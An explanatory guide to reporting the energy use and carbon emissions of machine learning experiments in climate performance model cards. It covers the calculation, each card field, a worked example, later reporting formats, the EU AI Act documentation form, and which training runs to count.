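# Reporting the energy use and carbon emissions of machine learning experiments in a model card

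## What the card is for and the quantities it uses

A climate performance model card is a short table that researchers publish alongside a machine learning model or paper. It records how long their computations ran, how much power the hardware drew, where the hardware was located and how much greenhouse gas resulted. *Towards Climate Awareness in NLP Research* (Hershcovich, Bingler and colleagues, 2022) proposed the best-known version, which has eleven fields. That version was written for natural language processing (NLP), the branch of machine learning that deals with text, but almost nothing in it is specific to text. It is meant for people who know little about the machines they use, so the arithmetic is a single multiplication. Nearly all the difficulty is in finding the right numbers.

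### Power and energy

Power is the rate at which a device uses electrical energy. It is measured in watts (W), or joules per second. Energy is power multiplied by time and is usually measured in kilowatt-hours (kWh). A device that draws 1,000 watts for one hour uses 1 kWh.

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is the kind of chip that does most of the arithmetic in training a neural network. One that draws a steady 300 watts for ten hours uses 300 × 10 = 3,000 watt-hours, or 3 kWh. Eight such GPUs running together for ten hours draw 2.4 kilowatts in total and use 24 kWh. Some authors count in device-hours instead, where a device-hour is one processor or GPU in use for one hour. The eight GPUs make 80 device-hours at 0.3 kWh each, which is again 24 kWh. Multiplying the 80 device-hours by the 2.4 kilowatts would wrongly give 192 kWh, because it counts every GPU eight times.

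Watts and kilowatt-hours are easy to confuse. Hershcovich and colleagues write at one point of emissions "per watt consumed", although their table uses the correct unit, grams per kilowatt-hour. A watt is a rate of energy use, so readers can't calculate the energy used from a card that gives a wattage but no running time.

The easiest wattage to find is the thermal design power (TDP) that manufacturers list for each chip. Intel describes TDP as a target for engineers choosing a cooling system, and defines it as the average power a chip draws at its base frequency, with all cores active, under a demanding workload that Intel chooses. From the 12th generation of its processors onward, Intel calls this figure Processor Base Power. A processor draws less than its TDP under light loads and can draw more for a limited time, for instance when it briefly runs faster than its normal speed. In its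 *Performance Index*, Intel calls TDP "an often-misused term" and warns that the industry has no standard for it. Two manufacturers' TDPs are therefore not strictly comparable, and neither measures the power drawn in a particular experiment. Hershcovich and colleagues ask for the peak power of the main hardware, but they accept the sum of the components' TDPs as a reasonable proxy.

### From electricity to greenhouse gas

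Power stations emit several greenhouse gases, which warm the planet by different amounts per ton. CO2 equivalent (CO2eq) expresses them all as the amount of CO2 with the same warming effect. The conversion multiplies the mass of each gas by its global warming potential, which is the energy that one ton of the gas absorbs over a set period, relative to one ton of CO2. The US Environmental Protection Agency's guide *Understanding Global Warming Potentials* gives 27 to 30 for methane and 273 for nitrous oxide over the usual period of 100 years. If a power station releases 400 grams of CO2 and 1 gram of methane, it emits 427 to 430 grams of CO2eq. Over 20 years, methane's potential is 81 to 83, and the same gases would come to 481 to 483 grams. The choice of period is a convention, and cards use 100 years more or less by default because published emission factors do.

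Carbon intensity, which the card calls the energy mix, is the number of grams of CO2eq emitted per kilowatt-hour of electricity. It depends on the fuel. *Towards the Systematic Reporting of the Energy and Carbon Footprints* (Henderson, Hu and colleagues, 2020) cites a median of 820 g/kWh for coal and a mean of 24 g/kWh for hydroelectricity, both over the full life cycle of the energy source. A grid blends such sources, so its intensity falls in between and changes with the blend. For 2025, *Electricity 2026* (International Energy Agency, 2026) gives averages of 435 g/kWh for the world, 170 for the European Union, 530 for China and 695 for India. These 2025 figures count only the CO2 emitted during generation, so an author who copies one into a card that asks for CO2eq should note in the comments that it leaves out other greenhouse gases and the rest of the life cycle.

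### The formula and its errors

With these quantities in hand, the formula is:

hours × kilowatts × grams of CO2eq per kWh = grams of CO2eq

The first two factors give energy, and the third converts energy to emissions. At the world average, the job on the eight GPUs above would cause 10 × 2.4 × 435 = 10,440 grams of emissions, or about 10.4 kg. The same job would cause about 4.1 kg on the EU's average grid and 16.7 kg on India's.

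Because the formula is a product, an error in any factor changes the result by the same percentage. If the GPUs really drew 20% more than 300 watts, the true emissions are also 20% higher. Errors in several factors multiply. An author who puts both the power and the carbon intensity 20% too low gets 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the true figure, which is 36% too low. Errors can also offset each other. If the hours are 10% too high and the power is 10% too low, the total is off by only 1%, and someone who checks only the total will not notice either error. Measuring power to the nearest watt is therefore of little use if the author is guessing which country the server was in, and effort should go to whichever factor the author knows least well.

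The formula can also be used to check reported figures, since dividing emissions by energy should give a realistic carbon intensity for the grid. Henderson and colleagues reported that the experiments in their own paper used 24.344 kWh and emitted 8.021 kg of CO2eq. That works out to about 329 g/kWh, which is plausible for a grid that mixes fossil and low-carbon sources. A result of 0.3 or 329,000 g/kWh would indicate a unit error, such as confusing watts with kilowatts or grams with kilograms.

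The product leaves out two things. The first is the electricity that a data centre uses for cooling, power conversion and other overhead. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) accounts for this overhead and is the centre's total energy divided by the energy that reaches its computing equipment. At a PUE of 1.1, the site uses 1.1 kilowatt-hours for every one that reaches the servers. The second is the emissions from making and disposing of the hardware, which Pathania, Bamby and colleagues (2025) call embodied emissions in *Calculating Software's Energy Use and Carbon Emissions*. The card's formula covers only operational emissions, which come from running the hardware.

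### Three ways to get the power figure

Hours come from a log and carbon intensity from a published table, but power requires a choice of method. *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption* (Fischer, 2025) describes three methods for determining power.

- A static estimate is a fixed catalogue wattage, usually the TDP of the main processor, multiplied by the running time. It takes no equipment beyond a clock, but it assumes that the hardware draws the same power whatever it is doing.
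- A dynamic estimate comes from software that reads or models the processor's power at short intervals during the run, multiplies each value by the length of its interval and adds up the results. For central processing units (CPUs) the usual source is Running Average Power Limit (RAPL), the energy counters built into Intel and AMD processors; for Nvidia's GPUs it is the company's software library NVML, or the command-line tool built on it, nvidia-smi.
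- An external measurement is a reading from a meter between the machine and its electricity supply, so it includes the fans, the memory and the losses in the power supply. Fischer did it with a household energy meter of a type that sells for under ten euros and a camera pointed at the display, though this is hardly an option for someone renting a share of a distant server.

Pathania and colleagues, who surveyed 21 tools, classify both software counters such as RAPL and plug-in meters as "monitoring", and reserve "estimation" for methods such as TDP. An author who reads RAPL and writes "we measured the energy" is correct by their definitions but not by Fischer's, and can avoid the problem by naming the instrument.

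### How the card came about

The term "model card" comes from *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), which proposed that anyone who releases a trained model should publish a record of one or two pages with it. Commercial face recognition systems were already in use when researchers found that they failed far more often on darker-skinned women. Concerned about such bias, Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to write down what a model is for and to break down its performance by characteristics such as age, sex and skin type. Their suggested headings run from intended use to ethical considerations, but do not cover energy use or carbon emissions.

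Several tools for estimating emissions appeared separately at about the same time. *Quantifying the Carbon Emissions of Machine Learning* (Lacoste, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) introduced an online calculator that estimates CO2eq from the type of GPU, the training time and the region of the server. *Energy Usage Reports* (Lottick, Susai and colleagues, 2019) introduced a Python package that generates a report and translates the result into everyday terms such as miles driven by car. Henderson and colleagues followed with experiment-impact-tracker, which reads the hardware's power during the run and produces a statement for the paper. They considered multiplying hours, TDP and carbon intensity too rough, because that calculation usually ignores the CPU and assumes that the GPU is fully busy throughout.

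By 2022, Hershcovich and colleagues judged that few researchers in their field had adopted these tools, so they asked for less. They returned to the simple multiplication, put it in a table that authors can fill in by hand, and recommended the automated tools for the calculation but did not require them. They presented the table as an extension of Mitchell's model cards and of the impact statements that conferences had begun to request.

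Hershcovich and colleagues based their reporting rules on the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a framework that many companies use to account for their emissions. They adapted its five principles to machine learning. To be relevant, the figures should reflect the model's training, evaluation and deployment and help the people who will use them to make decisions. For completeness, authors should report every relevant item, justify any gap and explain what data would fill it. For consistency, they should use the same method in every card, preferably with a common tool, and explain any departure from it. For transparency, they should disclose their assumptions and data sources so that an outsider can reproduce the figure.

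Hershcovich and colleagues changed the substance of the last principle, accuracy. The Protocol's version, which Deloitte's *Accounting and Reporting Principles* reproduces, requires companies to ensure that their figures are "systematically neither over nor under actual emissions", as far as they can judge, and to reduce uncertainty as far as practicable. Hershcovich and colleagues left out both requirements. They kept the milder demand for enough accuracy to support users' decisions, and added an instruction to report even when in doubt and to state the level of confidence. Elsewhere they write that "transparency is to be weighted over accuracy". An author may therefore use a method that errs in the same direction on every run and still satisfy the card's principles, provided the method is disclosed. The Protocol's principles do not allow a company to knowingly leave such a bias in its accounts.

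### Who uses a card, and for what

The card's first users are the authors who fill it in. Hershcovich and colleagues hope that working out the emissions of one project will lead them to set up the next one differently. Reviewers can check that the fields are there and that the multiplication is correct. People choosing a model can compare the emissions of running each candidate, and may find that a published model saves them from training their own. A shared bias does little harm to this comparison, because two models keep the same ranking if the power figure on both cards is a quarter too low.

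The bias matters more for institutions that add up their emissions, because it carries directly into the total. Hershcovich and colleagues suggest that institutions try the cards for this purpose, and mention that ETH Zurich and the University of Zurich had begun to count their emissions from energy use and flying and intended to include computing. They assign the electricity for experiments to the Protocol's scope 2, the indirect emissions from an organisation's own operations. A university that already counts its whole electricity bill there would count the same kilowatt-hours twice if it also added the cards for machines on its own premises. Rented cloud machines do not appear on that bill. According to *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), a working group revising the Protocol has proposed specifications that would place cloud and AI services in scope 3, among purchased goods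 and services.

No common standard settles these questions. According to the same 2026 framework, more than a dozen groups claim to be developing standards for AI emissions, but none of these standards is widely adopted. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act does require providers of general-purpose models to document energy consumption, which they can estimate from computing resources if they have no measurements. Other templates cover more than the 2022 card does. For example, *Towards Sustainability Model Cards* (2025) adds water consumption and separate averages for each task a model performs.

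Hershcovich and colleagues rule out using the card to judge the quality of research. The value of research often becomes clear only months or years after publication, so nobody can work out a sensible ratio of emissions to contribution when a paper is under review. Emissions also depend on the hardware, so marking papers down for them would penalise researchers who have only older, less efficient machines. Emissions calculated with the formula also depend on the carbon intensity of the local electricity. Within North America alone, the intensities that Lacoste and colleagues listed in 2019 ranged from 20 g/kWh in Quebec to 736.6 g/kWh in Iowa. On those figures, the same experiment, run on the same machine with the same results, would have emitted about 37 times as much in Iowa as in Quebec.

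## What to write in each field

Five of the card's eleven fields form a minimum card, which an author can fill in from a log, a specification sheet and the server's location. The other six add further information, mostly about emissions. A reader with only the minimum card can still estimate emissions by looking up the carbon intensity for that location and multiplying it by the energy use.

| No. | Field | Unit | What a usable answer contains |
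|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is the model publicly available? | Yes/no | A link to the weights, if yes |
| 2 | Time to train the final model | Time | Hours, and how many devices ran |
| 3 | Time for all experiments | Time | Hours, with a margin of error |
| 4 | Power of GPU and CPU | W | Total wattage, and which devices it covers |
| 5 | Location of the computations | Place | Country, plus the region if the country is large |
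| 6 | Energy mix at the location | gCO2eq/kWh | Carbon intensity, with source and year |
| 7 | Emissions of the final model | kg CO2eq | Result of the formula with the hours from field 2 |
| 8 | Emissions of all experiments | kg CO2eq | Result of the formula with the hours from field 3 |
| 9 | Average emissions for one inference | kg CO2eq | The figure, and what counts as one sample |
| 10 | Expected positive environmental impact | Notes | A concrete use, or the type of contribution |
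| 11 | Comments | Notes | Whether the figures are probably too high or too low, and why |

Hershcovich and colleagues also offer templates for papers and for model pages. The accompanying list of ten questions leaves out the comments field, so authors who work from it should add a line for comments.

### Availability, time and location

The answer in the availability field should be "yes" only if anyone can download the model's weights, the numerical values that training produced. People who have only the code would still need to train the model themselves. If people can only query the model through a paid service, the author should say so.

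The card has separate fields for the time to train the final model and the time for all experiments, because the final run is often a small part of the work. The time for all experiments includes the hyperparameter search, in which researchers train the model repeatedly with different settings to find the best ones. Hershcovich and colleagues admit that it is often hard to say when a project began or what counts as an experiment, but they prefer an estimate with a stated margin of error to an empty field. If a project has several final models, they ask for the time of the one that took longest to train.

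Location means the country where the server is located. If the machine is rented, this may not be the country where the author works. The country alone is too coarse for places like Canada or the United States, where carbon intensity differs greatly between regions. Cloud users can usually copy the region from their account settings.

Authors report location much less often than training time. Hershcovich and colleagues read a random sample of 100 papers from EMNLP 2021, a large NLP conference, and found that 28 gave a training time, 3 gave a location, and none gave energy use or emissions. Location is probably the easiest of the missing items to supply.

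### The power field

Summed TDP is an accepted proxy for peak power, so the author usually lists the processors the job occupied, looks up the TDP of each and adds them up. Eight GPUs rated at 300 watts come to 2,400 watts. If the server also has two CPUs rated at 200 watts, the sum is 2,800 watts. The field takes watts but the formula takes kilowatts, so the author has to divide the sum by 1,000 before multiplying by the hours, which must be elapsed hours rather than device-hours.

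Hershcovich and colleagues suggest running nvidia-smi as an alternative to checking the manufacturer's website. Its standard display shows each GPU's current power draw and power limit. The limit corresponds to peak power. Someone who copies the current draw while the GPU is idle may enter a small fraction of what it drew during training.

Hershcovich and colleagues also let an author count only the CPU for a job that relies heavily on it, or only the GPU for a GPU job. They set no threshold for when this is acceptable, but the rated wattages give a rough idea of how much it leaves out. In the server above, leaving out the CPUs removes 400 of 2,800 watts, or 14%. In a workstation with one 300-watt GPU and one 150-watt CPU, it removes a third. The real shares depend on how busy each part is, so the shortcut is poorly suited to a GPU job that also keeps the CPU busy preparing data. An author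 who uses it should name the missing part and its TDP so that readers can add it back.

The online question, "What was the energy consumption (GPU/CPU)?", is misleading because the explanation beside it refers to TDP, which is a power rating. Anyone who takes the question literally will enter kilowatt-hours, so a checker who finds a power figure without a unit should not assume that it is in watts.

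### The extended card

A carbon intensity figure needs a source and a year. Hershcovich and colleagues' example card, for the model ClimateBert, uses 470 g/kWh for Germany. The Green Software Foundation's *Software Carbon Intensity for AI and EU AI Act Environmental Compliance* (2026) gives about 350 g/kWh. Using the lower value would cut the reported emissions of experiments run in Germany by about a quarter, even though the experiments were the same.

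The two training emissions fields use the same formula with different hours. The ClimateBert card uses the hours that the field names suggest, although the paper's description of the final model's emissions directs readers to the time for all experiments. The formula gives grams and both fields take kilograms, so the result needs dividing by 1,000. If the experiments ran on several machines, the author should calculate the emissions for each machine and add the results.

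Hershcovich and colleagues tell authors not to report payments to climate projects as offsets. A team that has bought certificates for a ton of CO2 still enters the full emissions of its experiments.

Inference means running the trained model on new input. To get the average per sample, the author times the model on a batch of known size, applies the formula and divides by the number of samples. Suppose one 300-watt GPU in Germany processes 10,000 documents in three minutes, or 0.05 hours. The emissions are 0.05 × 0.3 × 350 = 5.25 grams, or about 0.53 milligrams per document. The field's official unit is the kilogram, but milligrams are easier to read. The author should also say whether a sample is a sentence or a whole document. The power entered should be that of the hardware that ran the test, which may be one GPU even if training used eight.

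This field shows whether training or use causes more emissions. If all the experiments for this model emitted 126 kg, users would have to process 240 million documents with it to emit as much. A small research model may never process that many, while a popular commercial one could do so quickly.

In the positive impact field, a concrete use is best, such as a tool that helps regulators find misleading environmental claims. Authors whose work has no direct benefit can state the type of contribution instead: fundamental theory, a building block, an applicable tool or a deployed application. ClimateBert's developers chose "building block tools". Hershcovich and colleagues rule out using the card to assess a model's net effect on the climate, so authors should not subtract the expected benefit from the emissions.

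In the comments field, the author says whether the figures are likely to be too high or too low. The author can also suggest how the next project could use less energy. Nearly everything else a checker needs also has to go here, because the card has no other place for it.

### What a checker needs in addition

The most important omission is the energy used, in kilowatt-hours. The card goes straight from hours, watts and carbon intensity to emissions. With the kilowatt-hours, a reader can recalculate emissions using a different carbon intensity. *Exploring the Carbon Footprint of Hugging Face's ML Models* (Castaño, Martínez-Fernández and colleagues, 2023) also recommends reporting kilowatt-hours, because energy use depends more on the software than emissions do.

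The number and model of the devices come next. A total of 2,400 watts could mean eight GPUs at 300 watts or six at 400, and a checker needs the model name to look up the TDP. The author should state how the power figure was obtained (static estimate, dynamic estimate or external measurement) and which parts it covers, since a GPU's sensor does not measure the rest of the server. The author should also state whether the emissions figure already accounts for the PUE, because readers may otherwise omit the overhead or count it twice.

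The name and version of any software tool matter because the tools make different assumptions. Bannour and colleagues (cited by Hershcovich and colleagues) tried several tools on an NLP task and got substantially different results. The dates of the runs help in estimating the carbon intensity, which changes over the years and over the day.

The last item should be a range for the emissions as well as the margin that Hershcovich and colleagues suggest for the total time, because the emissions estimate combines the uncertainty of every factor.

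Here is a completed record for an invented project in which a team trained a document classifier on a rented server in Frankfurt. The first eleven rows make up the card, and the last eight are the additions.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Publicly available | Yes, with a link to the weights |
| Time, final model | 10 hours |
| Time, all experiments | 150 hours (between 140 and 160) |
| Power | 2,400 W |
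| Location | Frankfurt, Germany |
| Energy mix | 350 gCO2eq/kWh (Green Software Foundation, 2026; rounded, year of data unknown) |
| Emissions, final model | 8.4 kg |
| Emissions, all experiments | 126 kg |
| Emissions, one inference | 0.53 mg per document, on one GPU |
| Positive impact | Building block; other teams can adapt the classifier to their own documents |
| Comments | Probably too high for the GPUs, which were not always busy. Too low for the whole server, because the CPUs are missing |
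| Energy | 24 kWh for the final model, 360 kWh for all experiments |
| Devices | 8 × Nvidia A100 80GB PCIe |
| Source of the power figure | Static estimate: TDP of 300 W per GPU |
| Parts covered | GPUs only, without the two 200 W CPUs, memory or fans |
| PUE | 1.2, according to the operator; the emissions above do not include it |
| Tool and version | Spreadsheet; nvidia-smi with driver 580 for spot readings |
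| Dates | 2 March to 30 April 2026 |
| Range | 86 to 134 kg for all experiments |

The report gives a range because the team was unsure of the hours and power. For the low end, the team assumed 140 hours at 220 watts per GPU, the lowest spot reading during training, which comes to 246 kWh. For the high end, it assumed 160 hours at full TDP, which comes to 384 kWh. The reported 126 kg is near the top of the range because TDP is close to the most these GPUs draw. The range does not cover errors in the carbon intensity.

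A checker can use this record to repeat the multiplication and to extend the estimate from the GPUs to the whole site. Adding the CPUs at their TDP raises the power to 2.8 kilowatts and the energy to 420 kWh. Multiplying by the PUE gives 504 kWh for the whole site, or about 176 kg of CO2eq. This is 40% more than the card states and outside the team's range, but the team has not made a mistake, because its range covers only the GPUs. A reader who had only the eleven fields could not have calculated the whole-site figure.

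### How later forms differ

Hugging Face, which runs a website for sharing models, describes its own format in *Displaying carbon emissions for your model*. The Sustainability Model Cards language of 2025, which its makers explain on the blog Modeling Languages, is a set of rules for writing a card that software can read. *AI-CARE* (Santosh, Baride and Rizk, 2026) presents a tool that reports a model's accuracy together with its energy use and emissions. The EU's *Model Documentation Form* is for companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. A dash in the table means the form has no entry for the item.

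| Item | 2022 card | Hugging Face | Sustainability Model Cards | AI-CARE | EU form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training time | Final model and all experiments | – | Hours | – | Elapsed days and chip-days |
| Power | W | – | – | – | – |
| Energy for training | – | – | kWh | kWh | MWh |
| Emissions from training | kg | g | Number with unit | kg | – |
| Location | Country | As precise as possible | Region | – | – |
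| Hardware | Wattage only | Type and number | Specifications | – | Type of chip |
| Inference | Emissions per sample | – | Energy and emissions per task | Energy and emissions | Number of operations |
| Water | – | – | Litres | – | – |

Hugging Face's format has five fields: emissions, source of the figure, training type, location and hardware. The training type is either pre-training, which builds a general model from a large data set, or fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model to a task. This distinction explains much of the difference between emissions of grams and emissions of tons, but the 2022 card has no field for it. Emissions must be in grams in Hugging Face's format, so an author who copies "126" from the record above would report 126 grams instead of 126 kilograms. The format has no fields for hours, power or energy, so a reader can't recalculate the emissions.

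Few people fill in the emissions field. Of the 170,464 models Castaño and colleagues counted on Hugging Face in March 2023, 1,417 (0.8%) reported emissions. Over 90% of those came from AutoTrain, Hugging Face's automated training service, which enters the figure itself. Irani, in *AI model cards in carbon.txt and an AI Sustainability Directory*, found about 2,500 models with reported emissions in 2026, but the share had fallen to 0.09% because the site had grown to 2.7 million models. About 650 of the entries did not follow the format. Reporting is rare even though, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, visitors can filter the site for models that report emissions, which gives those models some extra visibility.

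In 2023, Castaño and colleagues proposed adding energy in kilowatt-hours and training time to the format. Irani asked for training duration again in 2026, with energy and water to follow. Hugging Face's instructions still list the original five entries. Partial information still has some use. *Hugging Carbon*, a 2026 ICML paper, estimates the total training emissions of Hugging Face's open models from whatever emissions, energy, computing and model data their pages contain.

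The Sustainability Model Cards language includes energy, which helps readers check the other figures. Its published sample lists 100 hours of training, 25 kWh and 14.25 kg of CO2eq. Dividing energy by time gives an average of 250 watts, and dividing emissions by energy gives 570 g/kWh, a plausible value for a grid that relies mostly on fossil fuels. The software that reads these cards checks that every measurement has a permitted unit and that percentages lie between 0 and 1. None of the checks its makers describe compares emissions with energy, so readers should still do both divisions. The cards also include carbon offset credits, which Hershcovich and colleagues would leave out.

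AI-CARE is meant for comparing models. It reports energy and emissions separately for training and inference, and plots each model's total emissions against its performance. Santosh and colleagues used a fixed carbon intensity of 400 g/kWh for every model in their tests on five image data sets. This makes the comparison independent of location, but the emissions column then adds no information to the energy column. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories, they found that deeper networks performed only slightly better than compact ones and caused several times the emissions.

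AI-CARE can also combine the two results into a single score:

score = α × P + (1 − α) × (1 − C)

P is the model's performance and C its emissions, both rescaled so that the lowest value in the group becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The weight α is 0.5 unless the user changes it. Because of the rescaling, a model's score depends on which other models are in the group. Suppose model A is 90% accurate and emits 1 kg, and model B is 95% accurate and emits 3 kg. Both score 0.5. If someone adds a third model with 94% accuracy and 21 kg of emissions, B's score rises to 0.95 while A's stays at 0.5. The score is therefore unsuitable for a card, which people will read long after the comparison, whereas kilowatt-hours and accuracy do not depend on the other models in the group.

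### The EU form and its legal status

The EU form has a field for the "measured or estimated amount of energy used for training", in megawatt-hours and with at least two significant figures. The 24 kWh for the classifier's final model would become 2.4 × 10⁻² MWh. The provider must also describe the method in about 100 words. The wording does not rule out simply multiplying hours by TDP, but giving the result to two significant figures does not make a rough estimate more accurate.

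For inference, the provider reports the number of arithmetic operations in a benchmark task, along with the task and the hardware. The Green Software Foundation's paper lists energy for inference among the form's requirements, but the form has no field for it. The form also has no fields for carbon emissions or training location. So it can't replace a climate performance model card, though its energy figure could supply the number the card lacks.

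The form also covers training time, both in elapsed days and in days per type of chip. The chip days provide a good check on the energy figure. The form's example values, which only illustrate the number format, would fail this check. They include 400,000 days on Nvidia's A100 and 200,000 on its H100. At the rated 400 and 700 watts of the server versions, these chips would use about 7,200 MWh, but the example for energy is 100 MWh. In a real filing, a gap that large would mean that one of the figures was wrong or that they covered different periods.

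The provider gives the energy figures to the EU's AI Office or to national authorities, and only on request. The public and companies that build products on the model do not receive them. The Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*, an online copy of the relevant part of the EU's code of practice, only encourages providers to consider publishing some of the information.

The form is part of that code, which is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that the code is an adequate way to show compliance with the AI Act. Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but even they may document the same information without using the form. The Act is binding whether or not a provider has signed the code, and its Annex XI requires the "known or estimated energy consumption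 of the model". This requirement has applied since August 2025, but providers have until August 2027 for models released before then. Free and open-source models that meet the Act's conditions are exempt from the documentation duties unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk, so many academic projects are exempt.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that providers can be fined up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, even just for refusing a request for information.

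A provider that can't estimate its energy use because a computing or hardware supplier has withheld critical information may enter "N/A" in the form and say what kind of information is missing. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, argued that the Act contains no such exemption. He took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application*). The Commission had told him that it could only judge the code as a whole (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*). The inquiry ended on 8 October 2026, when the Ombudswoman encouraged the Commission to fulfil the Act's aims on energy data (European Ombudsman, 2026, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption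 data*).

Lagodinsky's reading seems to me the stronger one, at least for providers that know which chips they used and for how long.

Those two facts are enough for a static estimate, and the Act allows estimates. A provider that rents computing power and never learns which hardware it used has a better case for writing "N/A".

The EU has no official method for calculating the energy figure. The AI Act allows the Commission to set one through secondary legislation, but an internal note ranked energy reporting low among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The Commission has instead commissioned a study, and Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* reports that responses to a consultation will help develop a measurement framework and possibly an energy and emissions label. MLex's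 *AI model providers might face EU energy-efficiency labeling system* adds that the Act provides no legal basis for such a label. Each provider currently chooses its own method, so an official comparing two figures in megawatt-hours has to read both descriptions to check whether they cover the same hardware.

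## Which runs and which hours to count

Two energy figures can also differ because they cover different runs. ClimateBert's card lists 8 hours for the final model and 288 for all experiments, so a reader who confuses the two will be off by a factor of 36. An error in the power figure is unlikely to be nearly that large.

### The final run and all the others

The final run is the one that produced the published weights, including every training stage that led to them. The field for all experiments covers the final run plus all other computing the team did to get its results, including hyperparameter searches, debugging, failed runs and models for comparison.

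The count also covers ablation studies, in which researchers remove parts of a model to see what each part contributes. These often come after the final run, so an author who stops counting there will miss them. López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues studied the development of Moshi, a speech model from the French lab Kyutai, in *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026). Ablations and safety analyses took 11% of the project's compute, about three times as much as training the final models.

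Failed runs are easy to forget, but a run that crashes after six hours has still used six hours of electricity. Kyutai logged 3,534 runs for the newer parts of Moshi, and 42% of them failed. Most of the failed runs were short, so together they took only 10% of the compute. Debugging took another 3.9%.

The reported hours should cover each job from start to end. Training software regularly stops to test the model, and timing only the training steps leaves out these tests. In Moshi's case, they took 10% of the compute.

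Deciding when a project started is partly a judgment call. López-Rauhut and colleagues could count from the beginning because Kyutai was new and built Moshi from scratch. They point out that the start is harder to identify at institutes that can draw on their own earlier projects. A workable rule is to count from the first run whose result influenced the project and to give its date in the comments.

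For projects with several final models, Hershcovich and colleagues ask for the one that trained longest, but "longest" could refer to elapsed time or device-hours. A model that trained for 20 hours on 8 GPUs took longer than one that trained for 10 hours on 64, but used a quarter of the device-hours. Reporting only one model can also leave out most of the final training. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025) lists 13 final models from the OLMo family of open language models. The one that used the most energy accounts for 230 of their 913 megawatt-hours (MWh), about a quarter. Listing every final model in the comments is better.

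### Borrowed and shared base models

Many projects start from a base model that someone else trained. That training isn't part of the project, so it belongs in neither time field. The author should still name the base model and link to its card, because otherwise the new model will appear to have needed far less energy than it did. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) gives separate figures for the later Olmo 3 models. Training the base model with 7 billion weights took 315,366 kWh, about 68 times the 4,646 kWh used to turn it into the version that follows instructions.

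Energy can be counted twice when several published models share a base. Olmo 3 has two bases, and each was developed into both an Instruct model and a Think model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. If each of the four cards included the energy used to train its base, their figures would add up to 3.78 million kWh, although the final runs used only 1.95 million kWh.

The simplest solution is to give the base model its own card and list only the additional training on the cards of models built on it. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) also counts the base once if a company released both a base model and a fine-tuned version. An author could instead divide the base's energy equally among the models built on it, but then every share changes when someone releases another version.

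The total for all experiments has the same problem, because the models usually share one search and one set of failed runs. If the team repeats the project total on each card, it should also name the other models there and warn readers not to add the totals together.

### Clock hours and device-hours

The commonest mistake in the calculation is to combine the wrong hours with the wrong power. Take the earlier example of eight 300-watt GPUs running for 10 hours:

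| | Power of one GPU (0.3 kW) | Power of all eight (2.4 kW) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 clock hours | 3 kWh (wrong) | 24 kWh (right) |
| 80 device-hours | 24 kWh (right) | 192 kWh (wrong) |

The wrong answers are too low or too high by a factor of eight, the number of GPUs. A checker can find either mistake by dividing the energy by the device-hours, which should give a realistic power for one GPU. An answer of 192 kWh would mean 2,400 watts per GPU, eight times its rating. An answer of 3 kWh would mean 37.5 watts, too little for a GPU that is training a model.

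The card gives the unit for these fields only as "time", so "80 hours" could mean elapsed hours or GPU-hours. Writing "10 hours on 8 GPUs" avoids the ambiguity.

### How much development adds

Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, published an early and unusually complete record of one project, based on the logs of all the training for LISA, a model that analyses the grammar of sentences. The project lasted 172 days and took 4,789 jobs, some of which crashed within minutes. The jobs used 239,942 GPU-hours, or about 27 years on a single GPU. Training one model took 120 GPU-hours, so the whole project used about 2,000 times as much. Strubell and colleagues estimated that tuning the model for a new data set would take 24 jobs, or 2,880 GPU-hours, so the project total is a poor guide to the computation needed to reuse the model.

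Later projects differ widely:

| Project | Compute or energy for the whole project | Share of final training |
|---|---|---|
| LISA (2019 study) | 239,942 GPU-hours | 0.05% |
| Noor (2022) | 52.3 MWh | 80% |
| OLMo (2025) | 1,372 MWh | 67% |
| Olmo 3 (2026) | 8.34 million GPU-hours | 18% |
| Moshi (2026) | 3.26 million GPU-hours | Under 4% |

*A Holistic Assessment of the Carbon Footprint of Noor* (Lakim, Almazrouei and colleagues, 2022) estimates 10.7 MWh for research and development on Noor, an Arabic language model, and 41.6 MWh for training its four final versions.

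Some of the variation comes from which runs researchers count as development. In 2025, Morrison and colleagues counted 459 MWh for 813 development runs and 913 MWh for the final models, but six of those final models were internal experiments that the team never released. Counting their 84 MWh as development would raise development's share of the total from 33% to 40%.

The Olmo 3 figures cover a longer training process. Development took 68.5% of the GPU-hours in pre-training but more than 91% in every later stage, because each later stage needed its own experiments and had a fairly small final run. The total in the table also leaves out 4.9 million GPU-hours that the team used to generate synthetic training data. These hours belong in the field for all experiments, since the models could not have been trained the same way without the data.

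The 2026 paper compares its 82% share of compute for development with "~50%" in the 2025 paper, but it misreads the earlier figure. In the 2025 paper, development used half as much energy as final training, which is a third of the total energy, or 41% of the total GPU-hours. Development's share therefore grew more than the 2026 paper suggests.

The share of compute used for final training also depends on how novel the design is. In Moshi, it was 15.5% for the language model, a fairly standard design, but only 0.9% for the component that converts speech into a form the model can process.

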